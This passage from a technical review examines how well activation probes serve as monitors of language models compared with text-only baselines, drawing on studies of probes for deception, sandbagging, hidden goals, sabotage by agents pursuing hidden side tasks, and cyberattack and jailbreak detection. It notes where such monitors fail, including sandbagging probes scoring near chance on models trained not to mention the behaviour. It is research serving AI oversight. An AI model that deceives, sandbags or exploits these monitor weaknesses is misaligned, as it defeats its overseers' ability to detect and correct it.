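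The score depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used. When Tsatsos ranked the same toxic prompts against 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions, the same probes scored 0.944 to 0.998. Reporting only that comparison would make the probes look nearly perfect. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes still ranked prompts better than chance, so a large drop in recall like the one Wang and colleagues found can occur even when the probes retain some ability to rank toxic prompts above harmless ones.

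The probes' lead of 0.15 to 0.20 is over word-count classifiers trained on only about 400 prompts. Held-out groups often contain words that do not appear in those prompts, whereas the probes used activations from models pretrained on a large amount of text. A pretrained text classifier might have closed some of the gap.

### Separating format from purpose

A matched set can also cross two properties, so that each value of one occurs with each value of the other. Devbunova (2026) did this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* for probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova added the two missing combinations by including conversational prompts from a test and chat messages that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as benchmark questions.

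She first removed some easier clues. Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for chat messages, so she sampled chat messages to give both groups the same distribution of lengths. Some rewrites also contained a filled-in answer, which she deleted. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B then labelled the following shares of each group as tests:

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
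| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the usual training, the probe behaved almost exactly like a detector of benchmark layout. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe wasn't responding to formality. This result is much more specific than a comparison with prompt length, one of the two baselines Nguyen and colleagues used for a similar probe.

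Source and label still coincide, so the last column doesn't support Devbunova's reading that the probe had learned the underlying concept. All the chat messages, including the rewritten ones, come from ShareGPT, and the test prompts come from four other datasets. The conversational test prompts are opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, and such lines may give no sign that anyone is being tested. A probe could get all four groups right by recognizing these sources, and a word counter trained on the same data might too. When Devbunova tried the probe on AdvBench and HarmBench, which are tests, it labelled every prompt as ordinary use. The next step would be to test the probe on held-out sources of each kind.

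### Queries written to mislead

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to predict whether a user's request to a model with tools needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether carrying it out would change anything in the world, such as by making a booking. Half of their 1,600 training queries came from scenarios with one query for each of the eight possible combinations of these labels, so the topic alone could not reveal the labels of those queries.

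For a harder test, Choo and colleagues had GPT-5 write queries with a misleading clue. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests that the model should check live inventory, but the query already states the number it asks for. Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled each query without seeing the intended answer and checked that the query was clear and contained an identifiable false clue. The 220 queries that passed formed the test set. The researchers compared the probes with two kinds of word counter and with a linear classifier trained on the output of E5, a separate language model that turns each query into a single vector.

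| Classifier | All three labels correct, ordinary queries | All three labels correct, misleading queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| The same, plus character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 sentence vectors | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |

The probes' lead over the best text baseline grew from between 6 and 9 percentage points on the ordinary queries to between 19 and 24 on the harder set. Some of that growth was possible only because the text baselines scored lower on the harder set. The probes' scores also fell by more than 30 points, so the misleading words affected them too.

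The Llama 3.1 8B probe's lead over the best text baseline varied with the type of query. On queries with a false clue about outside information, the probe was right 73% of the time and the baseline 65%, a difference of six queries out of 77. On queries about changing something in the world, the scores were 97% and 79%. But the labelling rule for that property depends on the explicit verbs in the query, whatever the user ultimately intends, so "find a hotel" counts as only looking. The probe therefore did best where the label was closest to the wording. It may be able to pick out the verb that matters among several, which word counts cannot do, but its score is weak evidence of whether it understands a user's purpose.

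### Deleting the telltale words

Researchers can delete label-predicting words from existing prompts instead of writing new ones. *The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 study of probes for malicious requests, reports that deletion lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several models. The paper presents this as evidence that the probes relied on surface artifacts rather than reasoning about intent.

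Deleting the words that give the label away can also remove the meaning that justified the label. Without its last word, "How do I build a bomb" is no longer a request for anything harmful, so the original label may be wrong for the shortened prompt, and a detector of harmful intent should stop flagging it.

A probe with no signal left would also score about 0.5, not below 0.10. A score that low means the ranking is mostly reversed, and flipping it would give an AUROC above 0.90, so the activations still separated the two groups very well after the deletion. The ranking may have reversed because the harmful prompts lost more words, leaving fragments that looked especially unlike the harmful prompts in training. Deleting an equal number of words from the harmless prompts would test this. People should also relabel the shortened prompts, and a word counter should go through the same procedure.

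The paper's other test avoids most of these problems because its harmful and harmless prompts share a vocabulary. Standard probes did badly on it too, but training them on contrasting pairs improved them substantially in a small pilot study. Together with the results of Tsatsos, this suggests that much of the weakness comes from the usual training data.

Deletion makes more sense when the label concerns the model's behaviour and the deleted text merely describes it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Filtering out textual evidence of these behaviours, including system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On those models, the sandbagging probes scored 0.51, which is practically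 chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test. The missing text may not explain the whole gap, because the models also differ in other ways.

### When a difficult test set favours the probe

Selecting examples that a word counter gets wrong will make almost any other detector look better by comparison. Suppose a word counter and a probe are each right on 80% of prompts and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the prompts the word counter got wrong, the word counter scores 0% on them by construction, while the probe still scores about 80%. If the researcher instead kept only the prompts the probe got wrong, the scores would be reversed. Gururangan and colleagues chose as their "hard" sentence pairs the ones a text baseline got wrong.

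It's safer to write matched pairs without looking at either detector's outputs. Even then, a set designed to control for vocabulary may contain other clues. The two halves of each pair can differ in length, as in some XSTest groups, or in style, if a language model rewrote only one of them. Word order may also reveal the label to a classifier that can use it. Choo and colleagues did not select queries by testing the baselines, but they put a false clue in every query, which hurts word-count classifiers far more than ordinary use would. The probe's lead on such a set therefore depends partly on how many false clues the set contains.

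A monitor's score on matched pairs also does not predict how often it will raise false alarms in use. The Llama 3.1 8B probe in Tsatsos's experiment flagged 35% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful and about 1% of ordinary instructions. If one harmless request in 100 sounded harmful, the probe would flag about 1.3% of harmless requests overall. On a service for security researchers, one in five might sound harmful, and the probe would then flag nearly 8%.

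Real users' conversations include some difficult cases, so not all of them have to be written for the test. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that raise false alarms when professionals discuss biology in the same technical terms a dangerous request would use. A collection of such conversations tests whether a monitor can distinguish harmful purpose from shared vocabulary, and it is less likely than a constructed set to contain patterns introduced by the way the set was made.

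Researchers should therefore report scores for the probe and the text-only baselines on both the matched set and natural data from the intended use, with its usual mix of easy and difficult cases. If the probe leads only on the matched set, its advantage may be real but matter in few conversations. If it leads only on the natural data, researchers have reason to look for a surface feature that the probe uses and the text baselines missed.

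## Language models and other models' activations as baselines

A probe that beats a word counter may still do no better than a competent reader of the same text. Researchers therefore need baselines that can read for meaning, and these differ in cost, in how they fail and in the claim they test:

| Baseline | Cost per text | Typical failures | Claim it tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence embedding with a linear classifier | One pass through a separate, often small model | Loses details when it squeezes a long text into one vector | The probe uses more than a general summary of the text |
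| Prompted language model | One pass through a large model, plus any reasoning it writes | Depends on the prompt, refuses, or draws the line in a different place from the labels | The monitor catches what a capable reader misses |
| Fine-tuned language model | Training, then one pass through a small or medium-sized model | Trains badly, or does worse on new kinds of data | The monitor's lead comes from activations and not from having labelled examples |
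| The monitored model, asked to judge | One more pass, or a few tokens if the question follows the conversation | Has the same blind spots as the model it judges, and may lie | Reading the activations reveals more than asking |

### Sentence embeddings

Embedding models, such as the E5 model that Choo and colleagues used, give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A researcher can train the same logistic regression with the same labels on these vectors and on activations, which makes the comparison unusually fair.

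The drawback is that one vector has to represent the whole text. It may capture the topic of a long conversation but lose the "not" or the verb that determines the label. On Choo and colleagues' misleading queries, embeddings did no better than word counts. Embedding models vary a lot, though. Ashuach and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is about as large as the models they studied, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes on the model's own activations were only slightly better than the embeddings on factual questions and no better in mathematics.

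### Prompted language models

A prompted language model needs no training examples. The researcher gives it the transcript and a question, such as whether the assistant lied, and uses its answer as the score.

When the conversation itself settles the question, a language model reading the transcript does so well that a probe has little room to beat it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a language model to pick the true description of a conversation from a set whose other descriptions had one or two claims changed. With the transcript, the model closed 92% to 100% of the gap between its score on shuffled evidence and a perfect score. With written explanations that another model had produced from the activations, it closed 12% of the gap for one monitored model and about 25% for the other.

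*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios such as one where the model trades on an insider tip and then conceals it. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. GPT-4o performed comparably by reading the transcripts, even though the researchers had spent more effort iterating on the probe than on this baseline. In the insider-trading scenario, the transcript contains both the tip and the false explanation, so a reader can catch the lie by comparing them. These results therefore don't show that the probes detect anything a reader of the transcript can't.

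*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that the detectors on an earlier benchmark of lies often failed when applied to a new type of lie, particularly one that nobody could infer from the transcript alone. A probe would be most useful in those cases.

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) proposed a different comparison in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*. They give a language model the transcript twice, once alone and once with the probe's score for each token, and measure how much the scores help. Using the same model both times removes differences in skill between the two monitors. They describe the boosts as weak but encouraging.

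Even a clear boost could come from the labels used to train the probe rather than from the activations, since a prompted reader has not learned from labelled examples. Giving the reader scores from a text classifier trained on the same labels would show how much of the boost the labels account for.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, compares probes with a range of prompted language models. The task is to flag conversations that could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The language models often refused to judge such conversations, so instead of using a written answer, the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to two possible endings, "high-stakes" and "low-stakes". This also produced a graded score rather than a yes-or-no answer. The researchers wrote four prompts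 and chose one for each model using separate development data. The choice of prompt made a large difference, especially for small models.

The largest prompted models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, had higher AUROCs than the probes, which scored about the same as prompted models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The gap was clearer at a 1% false-positive rate, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best prompted model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, while their probe needs about 16,000 once the activations have been computed.

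A language model used as a text-only baseline should not share the monitored model's blind spots. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on politically sensitive questions that models developed in China are known to answer falsely. All their probes scored at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. They say nobody can identify these falsehoods from the transcript alone. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which does not share the censorship, labeled the answers by reading them, so a text-only baseline could have matched the labels. The result still matters for an operator who has access only to models developed in China, the situation they had in mind.

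### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning is the best control for what a probe learns from its labels, because it gives the text reader the same labelled examples.

McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the synthetic conversations they used to train their probes. Llama 3.1 8B did better than the probes on the realistic test sets, and the larger Gemma 3 12B did worse. The researchers suspect they had not tuned Gemma's training enough. Changing only the number of batches processed before each weight update raised Gemma's AUROC on one development set from below 0.7 to about 0.9. When a probe beats a fine-tuned model, the reason may therefore be that the model was badly trained.

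They also tried adding labelled conversations from the same sources as the test sets. As few as 32 improved the probe considerably, and with more it outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. They acknowledge that they did not give these conversations to the fine-tuned readers, so the experiment shows the value of relevant labels more than that of activations.

Small fine-tuned classifiers can do well. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) studied how to detect when a model's answer contains anything unsupported by the documents it was given. LettuceDetect, a fine-tuned text classifier with 396 million parameters, scored 0.864. A probe on the activations of Qwen2.5 14B, trained on the same 15,090 labelled answers, scored 0.894. At the default threshold, however, LettuceDetect had the better balance of correct flags and missed cases. It also took 81 milliseconds per answer,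 compared with 198 for the probe, because Qwen had not written the answers and had to read each one for the probe.

The answers came from RAGTruth, the dataset on which the probes in *PARALLAX* scored near chance after training on far fewer examples. A text classifier with enough training can predict these labels quite well, so the labels don't explain the probes' low scores. Some of LettuceDetect's 0.864 comes from differences between the six models that wrote the answers, since unsupported content appeared in 9% of one model's answers and 56% of another's. When scored on each model's answers separately, LettuceDetect averaged 0.826.

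### Asking the monitored model

The monitored model can judge its own transcript in a fresh conversation, as any other language model would. It can also answer a follow-up question at the end of the original conversation, which takes less compute because the model has already processed everything before the question.

Kramár and colleagues tested the first arrangement on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes monitored Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of their prompted readers. The table compares the probe they selected for further study with three readers. The last row gives the overall error, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

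| Test prompts | Flash | Pro | Flash Lite | Selected probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 6.7% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 13.5% | 20.9% | 27.4% | 26.3% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 13.4% | 55.4% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
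| Attacks retold as stories missed | 20.7% | 33.9% | 41.8% | 42.5% |
| Weighted error | 2.04% | 2.21% | 3.71% | 2.64% |

Flash did best overall. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their other probes outperforms all the language models, but its weighted error was 2.50%, higher than Flash's and Pro's. The intervals around these figures are wide, so it is fair to conclude that the probes were roughly as good as the two larger models and better than Flash Lite.

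In the individual rows, the probe was better at finding an attack buried in a long prompt or disguised by a known jailbreak, and Flash was better when the intent emerged over several turns or through a story. The probe's training data included only 41 attacks over several turns, so more examples might have narrowed that gap. When Kramár and colleagues sent Flash the 8% of prompts with the most uncertain probe scores, the combined error was lower than for either alone, though the intervals again overlapped.

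The comparison somewhat favoured the probes. They had about 3,200 labelled training prompts and tuned thresholds, and the researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the run that did best on validation data. The readers had no labelled examples and returned only a yes or no, which left no threshold to tune. Eight alternative prompts did not significantly improve the readers' results.

Hollinsworth and colleagues studied eight models that developers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. This score had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for their most elaborate probe, so reading the activations gave no improvement on average over reading two output probabilities. However, these probabilities are not part of the text,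 and a monitor that accepted the models' written denials would have failed.

For each of the three largest agents carrying out hidden side tasks, the best probe flagged more of the sabotage steps at a 1% false-positive rate than either the agent's output probabilities or the agent reading its own transcript.

A probe can also beat a model's verdict just by learning how the labellers grade. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) controls for this. Language models judged summaries, and the researchers trained probes on the judges' activations to predict expert ratings. They also trained baselines on the same 1,280 expert-rated summaries, using only the probabilities the judge gave to its five possible ratings. The probe agreed with the experts better than the best baseline did in seven of eight combinations of judge and criterion. For fluency, the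 baselines closed most of the gap to the probe but still trailed it by 0.18 for one judge and 0.21 for another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Without that control, the gap between prompting a model and probing its activations can look larger than it is. Rathmayr and colleagues asked four models directly whether an answer contained unsupported content, and got AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728. Probes on the same models scored 0.879 to 0.894. But they used a single untuned prompt, and the one score below chance suggests that it did not work for Llama 3.1 8B. They describe all the prompting scores as lower limits.

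### When better readers come along

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced both. A text-only baseline's score is a lower limit on what the text reveals. A probe's lead over an older model can therefore disappear when a stronger model reads the same transcripts, while a probe that only ties or loses to the older model will usually not beat the stronger one. Testing a newer model is easy because it requires only the saved transcripts.

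Probes on newer models might beat a language model even where earlier probes lost. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that almost every probe they tried improved as the monitored model grew. They trained their probes on about 153,000 examples and compared them with Kimi K3, a 2026 model. The probes and Kimi K3 were close on overall ranking, but at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3.

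Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried three newer models as readers, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. These did worse than the best open-weight readers because their providers blocked many of the requests. The blocking is a drawback for an operator who would have to use the same services, but it doesn't show that the transcripts lacked the information. Researchers should report how many requests were blocked and how the reader did on the rest.

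Labels from an older model can also make a newer model look worse than it is. GPT-4o decided which conversations in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets were high-stakes. A newer model with better judgement would lose points wherever it disagreed with GPT-4o, while a probe trained on GPT-4o's labels would not. People should relabel a sample of the disagreements before concluding that the newer model is worse.

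### Another model's activations

A prompted reader differs from a probe in too many ways to isolate what the monitored model's activations contribute. A cross-model probe changes only the model that supplies the activations. Researchers give the transcript to a different model, record that model's activations, and train the same kind of probe on the same labels, which still describe the monitored model, for instance whether it answered correctly.

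A cross-model probe is a text-only baseline for the monitored model because only text passes from one model to the other. The probe cannot use the monitored model's weights, activations or output probabilities, but unlike a word counter, it can use another model's rich representation of what the text means. If it does as well as a probe on the monitored model, the label can be predicted from what any similar model represents when it processes the same text.

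Claims of privileged access need a baseline that uses another model's activations. Suppose a probe on Llama predicts Llama's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.80, and a classifier using word counts scores 0.65. The 0.15 lead might come from information specific to Llama, such as whether it has stored a particular fact, or equally from the general understanding that lets any good model recognize a hard question. If a probe on Qwen also scores 0.80 on Llama's mistakes, general understanding is enough to explain the lead.

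Cross-model probes can also be useful monitors. The probes in *Grounding Probes* read the activations of a model that had not generated the answers, so one probe could check the output of six models, including two with closed weights. Rathmayr and colleagues retrained it with one generating model's answers left out at a time and estimate that this lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. They did not test probes on the generating models' own activations, so it is unknown whether those would have done better.

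The other model should be at least as capable as the monitored model, because a much weaker one would make almost any probe seem to have privileged access. Preferably, the comparison should include several other models, and each model should take a turn as the one being predicted. Privileged access would mean that each model's activations are best for predicting its own behaviour. If Gemma's activations are best for predicting both Gemma's mistakes and Llama's, Gemma just has better representations.

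### Why agreement between models can hide an advantage

Ashuach and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They recorded activations at the last token of a question, before the model answered, and trained probes to predict whether the answer would be correct. Three datasets tested factual knowledge and two tested mathematics.

On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no general advantage over other models' activations. Gemma's activations did predict its factual answers slightly better than other models' activations did, but Gemma was also usually the best outside model for predicting Llama and Qwen. This suggests that Gemma has better representations rather than privileged access.

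Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the models were too similar for the test to work. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If Llama's activations showed exactly whether Llama would be right, and nothing about Qwen, a probe on Llama would still predict Qwen's result on about 80% of factual questions. This would hide any advantage of Qwen's own activations.

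Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the probes on just the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. In the example, the probe on Llama would be wrong on all 20 of these. They still trained the probes on all the questions, because a probe on Llama trained only on the filtered ones could learn to predict Llama's result and reverse it. That would give the right answer about Qwen without any information about Qwen.

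On the disagreements, own-model probes were ahead in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The reported advantage of about 5% is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, so the difference in AUROC is smaller. In a version of the test that added Qwen3 32B as an outside model, the three original models' own probes led by 0.015 to 0.034. On MATH, the larger of the two mathematics datasets, own-model probes were behind by 0.004 to 0.011.

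The probes' scores can also be calculated from the two ways of reporting the factual advantage. A lead of 0.034 that closes 6.8% of the gap to a perfect score means that the best outside probe scored 0.50 and the own-model probe about 0.53. The same calculation for the other combinations gives own-model scores of roughly 0.50 to 0.57 averaged over layers, and only about 0.53 to 0.59 even at the best layer. The advantage seems to be real, but the own-model probes were barely better than guessing on these questions.

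The test also exaggerates the advantage. In the example with 20 disagreements, a probe on Qwen's activations that guessed at random would be right on ten, and one on Llama's activations would be right on none. Qwen's activations would appear to hold private information about Qwen when Llama's actually held private information about Llama. Since the probe on the predicted model's own activations did better for every model, at least some models' activations must carry information about their own answers. But the size of the gap on disagreements does not measure what an operator would gain by using the monitored model's activations. The full test sets estimate that gain, which was close to zero.

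A likely reason for the difference between facts and mathematics is that whether a model remembers an obscure fact depends on its own training, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem is mostly in the problem. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through the model, which fits with the model looking up the fact as it processes the question. Even for facts, much of the signal came from the topic. Probes given only the names and nouns from a question kept between 54% and 75% of their original lead over chance.

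### Other evidence on privileged access

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a similar result for a different label. The researchers trained probes to predict which steps in a model's written reasoning were important. Probes on another model's activations for the same reasoning were as accurate as probes on the model that wrote it, for every pair of models they tried. The two probes also usually agreed on whether a step was important.

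Other experiments train the models themselves to make the predictions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how a model's answers would change if the prompt changed. Each trained on data about itself and on data about the other model, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for models explaining themselves. The explaining model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself.

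By contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explained themselves better than other models could, even when the other model was more capable. They learned to describe what features of their activations represent, how changing those activations would affect their output, and which parts of the prompt mattered. This may not conflict with the negative results, because two of these three tasks are about the model's internals, while the negative results concern answers and reasoning that appear in the text.

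*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such an advantage follows from architecture, because a model already works in its own activation space while another model has to learn to translate from it. That is a good objection to calling the ability introspection, but it matters less for monitoring, where an own-model advantage is useful whatever its cause. The objection also doesn't apply to cross-model probes, because researchers train each probe directly on the activations it will read, so it has no translation to learn.

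A monitor's advantage over a cross-model probe could come from the monitored model's weights or from something about the original run. The operator can use the weights again by running the same model on the saved transcript, so a claim about the original run needs a further baseline in which the same model rereads the text. For the behaviour that Oldfield and colleagues studied, the original run was hardly needed.

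## Measuring what activations add to the text

The difference between a probe's score and a text-only baseline's score shows which detector is better on its own. An operator can also run both, but the difference doesn't show how much that would help, because two detectors with similar scores may catch different cases.

### Two ways to compare

Let *A* stand for the activations, *B* for the information the baseline uses, and Perf for a measure such as AUROC. The difference of scores is

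Perf(*A*) − Perf(*B*)

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt and colleagues propose a different comparison:

Perf([*B*; *A*]) − Perf([*B*; **0**])

The square brackets join two lists of numbers end to end. One classifier is trained on the baseline's numbers (*B*) followed by the activations, and the other on *B* followed by zeros. The zeros only keep the two classifiers the same size, so training the second on *B* alone also works. The conditional gain is the first classifier's improvement over the second.

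The two measures can have opposite signs. Suppose a test contains 100 lies and 100 honest answers. A word counter scores 80 of the lies as 1 and everything else as 0. A probe scores only 60 lies as 1, but these include all 20 that the word counter missed.

| Detector | Lies caught | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word counter | 80 | 0.90 |
| Probe | 60 | 0.80 |
| Sum of the two scores | 100 | 1.00 |

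A lie and an honest answer with the same score count as half a correct ranking. The difference of scores is −0.10 and the conditional gain is +0.10. Replacing the word counter with the probe would be a mistake, but running both would catch every lie.

The conditional gain minus the difference of scores equals Perf([*B*; *A*]) − Perf(*A*), which is what the text adds to the activations. With enough training data, this quantity should not be negative, because a classifier can give useless inputs a weight of zero. So a probe that beats a baseline should also add something to it, and a probe that loses to the baseline may still add something. With limited data, extra inputs can make a classifier worse, so this quantity can be slightly negative.

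Hewitt and colleagues use parts of speech as their example. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a classifier that sees only the word does well. Activations that resolved only the ambiguous cases, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb, would score worse than the word alone, even though they contain exactly the information the word lacks. The choice of measure changed one of their findings about RoBERTa. Information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers when they used the difference of scores, but when they used conditional gain, they found that what faded was mostly information the word's starting vector already supplied, and that the rest lasted much deeper into the model.

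The two measures sometimes agree. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had solved a hard mathematics problem. Their text baseline used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked and where the final answer appeared. The probe's AUROC was 0.035 higher than the baseline's, and adding the probe's score to the baseline raised the baseline's AUROC by 0.037. The text features therefore added only about 0.002 to the probe's AUROC.

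### Five blocks and one extra column

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured the conditional gain over a much broader baseline. They tried to predict errors by Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and has to recall its identifier in a public catalogue. The answer counts as an error if it includes an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task is multiple choice. Li and colleagues divided everything they knew about an answer, apart from the activations, into five blocks:

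| Block | Recalling identifiers | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | The identifiers in the response | The chosen letter |
| Surface form | Length, format, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths and shared words |
| Text | The full response | The text of the chosen option |
| Probabilities and samples | Token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, stated confidence | Probabilities of the four letters, agreement between repeated answers |
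| Prompt | The prompt and the type of task | The question and all the options |

The fourth block means this baseline uses more than text, and its repeated answers require running the model several more times. The gain over all five blocks therefore measures what activations add for someone who already has the text, the output probabilities and several sampled answers.

Li and colleagues combined the blocks by stacking, which means training a classifier on the scores of other classifiers. They trained a separate logistic regression on each block, so that every answer had five scores, and a final logistic regression to predict errors from those scores. Joining the blocks into one list instead would have put tens of thousands of word and character counts next to a handful of probabilities. They then retrained the final classifier with a sixth score, which came from a logistic regression on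 the activations. The other five scores stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the sixth.

The final classifier should learn only from scores for answers that the block classifiers did not train on. A word counter with tens of thousands of features can memorize its training examples, so its scores on them would look far more reliable than they are. Li and colleagues therefore split the training data into three parts and scored each part with classifiers trained on the other two. *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates* (2026) took a similar precaution when testing whether adding scores from childhood essays to six background variables improved a prediction of later depressive symptoms. It found no detectable improvement.

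For the activations, Li and colleagues used a layer 70% of the way through each model, chosen in advance. They averaged the vectors over the identifier tokens in the first task and used the answer letter's vector in the second. The table gives AUROCs on held-out data, with the difference of scores calculated from them:

| Task and model | Five blocks | Activations alone | Both | Difference of scores | Conditional gain |
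| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiers, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | −0.0451 | +0.0016 |
| Identifiers, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | −0.0564 | +0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | +0.0094 | +0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | +0.0451 | +0.0596 |
| Multiple choice, Llama, with its full response in the baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | +0.0227 | +0.0387 |

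All the conditional gains have 95% intervals above zero. On identifiers, the activations look impressive alone but add almost nothing to the baseline.

Part of the reason is that a baseline at 0.9889 leaves only 0.0111 to gain. The gains are much more alike as shares of the remaining distance to 1: about 14% for both models on identifiers, 16% for Qwen on multiple choice, and 17% for Llama once the baseline includes its full response. Researchers should report the baseline's score next to the gain so readers can calculate these shares.

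The identifier baseline is also unusually strong because it can memorize repeated identifiers. Qwen's 693 erroneous responses contained only 238 different made-up identifiers, and a classifier given only the identifiers scored 0.983. An operator could do better still by looking up each identifier in the catalogue, so this task doesn't require a probe in practice.

Li and colleagues wanted to test on identifiers that had not appeared in training. But linking responses that shared a prompt or an identifier put 99% of them in one connected group, so such a split was impossible. They instead divided the identifiers into five sets and tested on one set at a time. The baseline scored 0.809, the activations 0.832 and the two together 0.838, a gain of 0.0285 over the baseline. They also changed the labels and the activations, so this gain is not directly comparable with 0.0016, but it does suggest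 that activations are more useful when identifiers are harder to memorize.

### How the baseline changes the gain

When the full response was added to the text baseline, the gain from activations on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.060 to 0.039 for Llama, but only from 0.029 to 0.028 for Qwen. Llama's gain fell more because the original baseline had left out most of its response, which was typically 886 characters long, while Qwen usually gave just a letter. For an operator who can read the whole response, 0.039 is the better estimate for Llama. However, if Llama gave its letter before the explanation, the full-response baseline also used text that came after the token the probe used.

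Removing information from the baseline has the opposite effect. Li and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test without the probabilities and repeated samples, which left a purely text-only baseline:

| Model and baseline | Baseline | With activations | Conditional gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, all five blocks | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Qwen, text only | 0.568 | 0.825 | 0.257 |
| Llama, all five blocks | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
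| Llama, text only | 0.560 | 0.782 | 0.222 |

The gain became four to nine times as large even though the final detector got worse, so someone who compared only gains would choose the worse detector.

The larger figures are the relevant ones for the narrower claim about text. By those figures, Qwen's activations revealed far more about its errors than word counts did. But most of that information was also available without activations, since the block of probabilities and samples scored 0.826 alone and the activations scored 0.829.

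Even the five-block baseline did not include another language model's judgement of the answer. A stronger model could have spotted many wrong choices by answering the questions itself. Stacking makes this easy to test, because the stronger model's score can be added as another column. If a cross-model probe's score is added too, any remaining gain from activations would be evidence about the monitored model in particular.

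A combined baseline can also be worse than one of its parts. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the five blocks together scored 0.820, slightly less than the 0.826 for probabilities and samples alone. The gain from activations was therefore 0.023 over the best detector without them, rather than the 0.029 measured against the combined baseline. Li and colleagues checked for this problem and had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 0.02.

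The problem is larger in *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026). The paper uses sets of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. A probe on Qwen2.5 7B predicted whether changing the detail would noticeably lower the model's confidence in the correct answer. Adding activations to a baseline of nine measurements, including output entropy (how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are), raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067. But a classifier using entropy alone scored 0.727, so the gain over the best single baseline was only 0.045. Even the 0.067 gain had a 95% interval that included zero.

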